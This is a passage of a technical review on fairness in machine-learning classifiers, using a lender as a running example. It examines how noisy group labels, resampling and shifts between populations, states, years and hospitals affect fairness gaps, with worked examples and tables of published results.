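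The method needs the error rates, which a lender can estimate from a sample of verified records or with statistical techniques for noisy labels. In a test on law school data, where the recorded race was wrong for 20% of one group, moderately inaccurate estimates worsened the results only slightly.

In-processing does not always tolerate errors this well. *FairSplit* trains a classifier on photographs of celebrities and penalises predictions that depend on the recorded group. Its demographic parity gap was 18.3 points with correct records, 28.3 points with 10% of them flipped and 53.1 points with 30% flipped. The gap without any fairness method was 52.8 points, so flipping 30% of the records removed the whole benefit. The errors probably hid some of the dependence and so weakened the penalty relative to accuracy, while the experiment kept the training settings unchanged. Prediction quality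 also rose to roughly that of the model trained without a fairness method, as expected if the penalty had stopped working.

### Training with knowledge of the errors

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, reconstruct the true rates from the recorded ones. Suppose the lender knows that 20% of the records are wrong in each group. Its base model approves 184 people recorded as women and 316 recorded as men. If W and M are the true numbers, then

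0.8W + 0.2M = 184 and 0.2W + 0.8M = 316

The solution is W = 140 and M = 360, which matches the lender's original table. The same calculation corrects the number of women from the recorded 440 to 400, so the true approval rate for women is 0.35. Celis and colleagues apply their fairness constraint to these reconstructed rates during training.

The method works with more than two groups and allows for errors in future records, but it needs the probability of every possible mix-up between groups. Each group's records must also be right more than half the time. Solving the equations magnifies chance fluctuations, especially as the error rate approaches 50%. On Adult and COMPAS, the method usually gave fairer predictions than an unconstrained classifier, with little loss of accuracy.

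Wang and colleagues developed two methods that guard against the worst case. One needs only an upper limit on the error rate in each group. If errors don't change a group's recorded size, the mix of people recorded in it can differ from the true mix by at most the error rate. So if a classifier approves the recorded groups at equal rates, the true approval rate of a group with 20% errors could still differ from the overall rate by 20 percentage points. The method prevents this by requiring fairness for every mix of people within that distance of the recorded one.

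The other method needs a small additional dataset with both true and recorded groups, which it uses to estimate how likely a person with a given record is to belong to each true group. It then requires fairness for every assignment of people to groups that is consistent with these probabilities. This makes it less conservative than the method that uses only error rates.

Wang and colleagues tested both robust methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on the Taiwanese credit card data, with three levels of education. As the error rate in the recorded groups rose from 10% to 50%, models with ordinary constraints on those groups violated the constraints for the true groups by a growing margin. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints for the true groups on average at every error rate, but they made more wrong predictions, especially the method based only on the error rates in the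 recorded groups. There was little unfairness to remove, since the unconstrained models exceeded the permitted differences by only 0.023 and 0.026.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, extend the error-rate method to rankings. They measure how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, within each group and between groups. When they flipped the recorded sex in up to 50% of Adult's training rows, an existing method for equalising these rates became much less fair. The fairness of their own method declined less. They estimate how many group labels are wrong using large pre-trained models that process both images and text. They also apply their method to detecting faked videos, where an AI-generated face has no true group to check the label against.

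### A direct comparison of 14 classifiers

Ghosh and colleagues compared methods that rely on the recorded group, methods that tolerate errors in it and methods that ignore it. They used four datasets: public health insurance and employment in California, law school admission, and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. They flipped recorded sex with a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, and repeated each experiment ten times. They introduced these errors into both training and test records but measured fairness with the true sex.

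| Kind of method | Number tested | Consistently good | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 2 | none | fairness changed with noise on three datasets |
| Relies on recorded sex | 7 | reweighing, exponentiated gradient | reject-option classification unfair on all four datasets; calibrated post-processing changed with noise on three; learned fair representations inaccurate on all four |
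| Tolerates errors | 3 | private learning | both methods by Wang and colleagues inaccurate on all four datasets |
| Ignores sex | 2 | adversarially reweighted learning | distributionally robust optimization inaccurate on two datasets |

Private learning is designed for data in which group labels have been deliberately flipped to protect privacy. Adversarially reweighted learning does not use data on sex. It trains a second model to find regions of the data where the main model makes many mistakes, and gives those cases more weight.

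The two post-processing methods were the least fair of the seven attribute-reliant methods even before Ghosh and colleagues added any errors, so their poor results may not be due entirely to the errors. Because the comparison leaves out threshold optimisation, it also provides little evidence about how such errors affect group-specific thresholds.

The good results for reweighing and exponentiated gradient also call for caution. At a flip probability of 0.5, recorded sex is random, so reweighing gives every row a weight close to 1 and almost any classifier satisfies exponentiated gradient's constraint. Neither method can correct anything there, yet both tended to have small gaps at every noise level. Most likely, a model without usable information about sex was already nearly fair on most of these datasets. Changing the violation that exponentiated gradient permits from 0.01 to 0.20 also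 made no meaningful difference to its resistance to noise. Flip probabilities above 0.5 add little to the test, because flipping 90% of the records mostly swaps the names of the two groups.

The fairness measure can also miss unfairness. Ghosh and colleagues subtract men's true and false positive rates from women's and average the two differences without taking absolute values, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. If women's true positive rate is 0.10 higher than men's and their false positive rate is 0.10 lower, the result is 0, even though decisions about women are more accurate on both rates.

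On three of the four datasets, adversarially reweighted learning was about as fair as the methods that use data on sex, but it did not achieve equalised odds on the employment data. A lender couldn't have predicted this failure without knowing the sex of at least some applicants. Ghosh and colleagues therefore warn that an organization that adopts such a method still needs some reliable group records to test it beforehand and monitor it in use.

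## Changes of population, time and data split

A fairness gap can change even if every record is correct. The measured gap varies by chance when the lender tests its model on a different sample of the same borrowers. The actual gap can also change if the lender expands into another state or keeps using the model for years, because the population may be different.

### Different samples from the same population

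In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested one pre-processing and three in-processing methods on Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion. They split each dataset at random ten times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. Their main fairness measure was the ratio of the groups' rates of positive decisions, which for the lender's base model is 0.35/0.60, or 0.58.

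The same method often gave very different ratios on different splits. On Adult, an in-processing method by Zafar and colleagues had perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but Friedler and colleagues thought its large variation might make it less desirable. The variation was much larger when the method corrected for race and sex together. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits. Islam and colleagues, however, later found low variance across training sets for most of the methods they tested.

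A new split changes both the model and the people used to test it. The firefighter test set has only about 39 people, so the ratio could vary a lot even if the model stayed the same. Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty isolated the effect of changing the test set in *Robustness of Fairness*. They trained logistic regression models once, with and without post-processing, and tested each on 800 samples drawn with replacement from the same held-out records (1,150 for COMPAS and 400 for South German Credit, a corrected version of German Credit). The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets, for models that didn't use the protected attribute as a feature.

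| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race), base model | 0.622 (0.015) | 0.217 (0.045) |
| COMPAS, post-processing for equal opportunity | 0.587 (0.015) | 0.035 (0.025) |
| COMPAS, post-processing for equalised odds | 0.586 (0.014) | 0.037 (0.028) |
| German Credit (age), base model | 0.774 (0.021) | 0.110 (0.059) |
| German Credit, post-processing for equal opportunity | 0.758 (0.021) | 0.080 (0.053) |
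| German Credit, post-processing for equalised odds | 0.748 (0.021) | 0.085 (0.054) |

The gap varied more than accuracy in every row, because accuracy uses all the test records while a true positive rate uses only the people in one group who have a positive label.

On COMPAS, post-processing made the gap smaller, and its standard deviation fell from 0.045 to 0.025. Most of that fall comes from taking absolute values rather than from greater stability. If the difference between the groups varies around 0, about half of the results are negative, and removing the minus signs squeezes them into a narrower range. The post-processed results are what one would expect from a difference that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.043, almost the same as before post-processing.

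On German Credit, post-processing reduced the average gap only from 0.110 to 0.080. With 600 training records and few people aged 25 or under, the lender would have too little data to set rules that equalise the true rates.

Friedler and colleagues didn't test post-processing methods, and Kamp and colleagues tested only those, so we can't tell from their results which kind of method varies least between samples.

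The choice of training data also affects individuals. In *Variance, Self-Consistency, and Arbitrariness in Fair Classification*, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained many models on different subsets of the data, keeping everything else fixed, and counted how often the models disagreed about each person. Some decisions were highly unstable. A lender's model could therefore have equal true positive rates across groups while some applicants' loans depended on which past borrowers were in the training data. A fairness gap doesn't measure this instability because it only compares group averages.

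### Changes in the groups' shares

Suppose the lender moves to a state where more of the applicants are women, but the women there resemble its earlier female applicants and the men its earlier male applicants. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show what happens to a fixed decision rule. If r₀ and r₁ are the rates of positive decisions in the two groups, and π is the share of people in group 1, the overall rate is

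P(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

In their example, the rates are 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. The overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as π rises from 0 to 1, but the rate within each group doesn't change, so the demographic parity gap is always 0.4. Likewise, if women rose from 40% to 60% of the lender's applicants, the base model would still approve 35% of women and 60% of men, but its overall approval rate would fall from 50% to 45%.

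True and false positive rates don't change either, since they are also calculated within each group. This is true for any fixed rule, including group-specific thresholds, so the lender has no reason to adjust the thresholds after this kind of change.

The overall rate may still matter, for example if the lender has limited money to lend. Taturyan and colleagues therefore designed an in-processing method that limits the gap and keeps the overall rate close to a target. It trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different mix of the groups, and combines them.

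Tests of the new method on Adult and COMPAS reweighted the test data to simulate different group shares. This reweighting can't change the gap between the groups, so the tests measure only how far the overall rate drifts from its target. That drift was smallest with the new method in every setting. On COMPAS, the new method had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than exponentiated gradient and a post-processing method. On Adult, all methods were within 0.005 of each other in accuracy under equal opportunity, but under demographic parity the new method lost more accuracy than the others when the permitted gap was small.

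### Changes within a group

A gap can change when the people within a group change, as the earlier example with normally distributed scores shows. Women's scores average 0 and men's average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The lender uses either one cut-off of 0.5 for everyone or separate cut-offs of 0 for women and 1 for men. Positive numbers again mean an advantage for men.

| Change in the applicants | Common cut-off | Group-specific cut-offs |
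|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0 |
| Women rise from 50% to 80% of applicants | 0.383 | 0 |
| Everyone's score falls by 0.5 | 0.341 | 0 |
| Only women's scores fall by 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.191 |
| Only men's scores fall by 0.5 | 0.191 | −0.191 |

The old group-specific cut-offs stay fair if both groups' scores fall by the same amount, but not if only one group's scores fall. If men's scores alone fell by more than 0.5, the group-specific cut-offs would become less fair than the common one. Noise can cause the same reversal, but here it happens even though all the records are correct.

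*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions that guarantee a fixed model's fairness gaps stay the same. The demographic parity gap stays the same if the distribution of the model's inputs within each group does not change, and the equalised odds gaps stay the same if the distribution within each combination of group and outcome does not change.

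One condition can hold without the other. If the share of women who repay changes, but those who repay and those who default each have the same features as before, the demographic parity gap can change while the equalised odds gaps stay the same, as with the rebalanced test sets described earlier.

A change in the population can also alter error rates without altering the demographic parity gap. Suppose the applicants look the same as before, but a quarter of the women who would have repaid lose their jobs after getting a loan and default. Approval rates don't change, so neither does the demographic parity gap. But if the job losses are unrelated to the women's scores, the false positive rate for women rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Whether a model stays fair when the population changes therefore depends on the fairness definition as well as the method.

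### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosting models to predict income in individual American states and tested each one in all the others. They compared an ordinary model with one that used group-specific thresholds to equalise positive rates between racial groups. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both varied substantially between states, sometimes improving and sometimes worsening. Thresholds that achieved demographic parity in one state could fail to do so in another. The results were similar for equal opportunity and on the four other census tasks.

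This transfer test didn't include pre-processing or in-processing, but the study also applied all three kinds of method within each state. Gains in fairness and losses in accuracy varied widely between states, even when models were used where they were trained. Adjusting thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Learned fair representations, a pre-processing method, reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others.

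A nationwide lender could use one model for the whole country or one for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the nationwide results of the two approaches. Positive numbers mean an advantage for White people over Black people.

| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Gap, one national model | Accuracy, separate state models | Gap, separate state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.817 | 0.177 | 0.828 | 0.169 |
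| Learned fair representations | 0.787 | 0.166 | 0.794 | 0.140 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 0.792 | 0.003 | 0.802 | −0.006 |

Separate models with thresholds were one percentage point more accurate than a national model with thresholds. Almost all of this improvement probably came from better predictions, because the base model improved by about as much. Although the national rates were nearly equal, rates within each state may still differ, since an advantage for White people in one state can cancel out an advantage for Black people in another. A lender that has to treat applicants fairly in every state should measure the gap in each one.

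Taturyan and colleagues compared in-processing with post-processing across states. They trained models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents are White. They set the methods to allow a gap of about 0.01 between White people and everyone else. None of the methods could use race when making a prediction, so the post-processing method was not the threshold optimisation described earlier. The table shows averages over the 11 states.

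| Method | Accuracy, trained for demographic parity | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy, trained for equal opportunity | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.751 | 0.081 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.763 | 0.036 |
| Post-processing | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.754 | 0.057 |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.765 | 0.022 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.640 | 0.003 |

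Exponentiated gradient and post-processing both had gaps several times larger than permitted, although they were still fairer than the base model. Post-processing had the smaller gap for demographic parity, and exponentiated gradient for equal opportunity. The second difference could easily be due to chance, because the post-processing results varied a lot across the five runs (standard deviation about 0.02).

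Shifty, an earlier method that guarantees fairness when the groups' shares change, had by far the smallest gaps. But its accuracy was close to the 63% that Ding and colleagues report for giving everyone in the country the same prediction, so its gaps were probably small because it predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

The states also differed in more than the share of each racial group. If only the shares had differed, a plot of a method's overall rate of positive predictions against the share of White residents would have had a slope equal to the gap between the groups' rates. For post-processing, the gap averaged 0.040, but the slope was more than five times as large. Californians must therefore differ from people of the same race in other states in ways that affect the predictions.

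### From one year to the next

Fairness was much more stable over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on national income data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. They compared the base model with learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds. Accuracy declined slightly for all four, while the demographic parity gaps barely changed. The results were similar for equal opportunity and for the other census tasks.

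The result for learned fair representations means little because this method had barely reduced the gap. The results for exponentiated gradient and thresholds are more encouraging because these methods had a small gap that could have widened.

Ding and colleagues do not explain why fairness was more stable over time than between states. One possible reason is that the income limit stayed at $50,000 while wages rose. More people with the same job, education and working hours would have passed the limit each year, making the old predictions less accurate. But the features probably changed little in four years, so the models would have continued to give each group positive predictions at about the same rate as before.

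If so, the result may not hold when one group's circumstances change quickly. The United States had no recession from 2014 to 2018, and a recession that mainly affected industries that employ mostly men would change men's features much more than women's.

### From one hospital to another

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models. Both were ordinary models without a fairness method, and the gaps are differences in accuracy between groups.

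The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and basic information about the patient. Ten versions of it were trained on 12,024 cases from two American states, then tested on new cases from the same source and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

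To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues tested separately whether the patients, their conditions and their photographs had changed. The median age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the United States. After they reweighted the data to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes, the conditions still differed significantly in three of the 27 categories. They then reweighted by condition as well and found that the photographs also differed. For example, among women aged 65 or over with one common type of skin growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

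Because all three had changed, none of the conditions that guarantee stable fairness held. Correcting only for the patients' ages would have left the other two causes in place.

The second model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general intensive care units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the cardiac units of the same hospital. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units and better in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the age gap would have missed this reversal. Group-specific thresholds chosen to help these patients in the general units could have increased their advantage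 in the cardiac units.

### Selective gaps in the training data

Newer prediction models might cope better with such changes. TabPFN, for example, is pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. It uses a table of labeled examples to predict the label of a new row without further training. The synthetic data come from networks of causes and effects, so TabPFN might rely less on accidental correlations that disappear in another population.

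Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN, fine-tuned TabPFN and three conventional models, all without a fairness method. They removed 70% of one subgroup from the training data and compared the results with those from a random sample of the same size (500 people). The table shows equalised odds gaps averaged over five runs. The Law School and Adult figures are also averaged over race and sex.

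| Dataset | People mostly removed | TabPFN, random sample | TabPFN, selective sample | Logistic regression, random sample | Logistic regression, selective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | women with high cholesterol | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Bank customers | older people with high incomes | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Law School | minority students with high test scores | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
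| Adult | women with long working hours | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

TabPFN was usually among the most accurate models, but it had no consistent advantage in fairness. The selective sample increased the gap for all five models on Adult but reduced it for all five on Law School and the bank data. Removing people from a disadvantaged group therefore doesn't always make a model less fair, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict without testing.

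*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tests three pre-processing methods with tabular foundation models, including the correlation remover. The most consistent method was to show the model only examples of people whose group is hard to guess from their other features, which reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. The evaluation used random splits, so the results don't show whether the improvement would survive a change in the population.

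### Training for the worst case

If a lender can't predict how its applicants will change, it can try to train a model that stays fair under many possible changes. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, represent a change by changing the weight of each person in the data, as if people like them had become more or less common.

Mandal and colleagues first show that a model trained with an ordinary fairness method can become unfair when the data change. On COMPAS, a pre-processing method gave a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02. Reweighting the data increased the gap to at least 0.20, even though the distribution of each individual feature stayed almost the same. A lender that compares old and new applicants one feature at a time could therefore miss a change that makes its model unfair. But the researchers searched for harmful weights on purpose,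 so the example doesn't show how often such changes happen.

The in-processing method extends the game behind exponentiated gradient. The learner's opponent now looks for the weights under which the classifier is least fair, and the learner is penalized for that unfairness. In an outer loop, the opponent also looks for the weights that cause the largest loss, so the learner can't keep the classifier fair by predicting very badly for some people.

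In experiments on standard datasets, the resulting classifier stayed fair under a wide range of weights, but accuracy fell as the required robustness increased.

Some loss is unavoidable. If the opponent can choose any weights, it can put all the weight for women on one woman the lender refuses and all the weight for men on one man the lender approves. The gap is then 1, however fair the lender's decisions are on average. Only a model that gives everyone nearly the same chance of a loan is safe from this, and such a model is useless for lending. The lender therefore has to limit the changes it protects against. Taturyan and colleagues consider only changes in the groups' shares, which keeps the problem manageable, but these changes don't alter a fixed rule's fairness gap.
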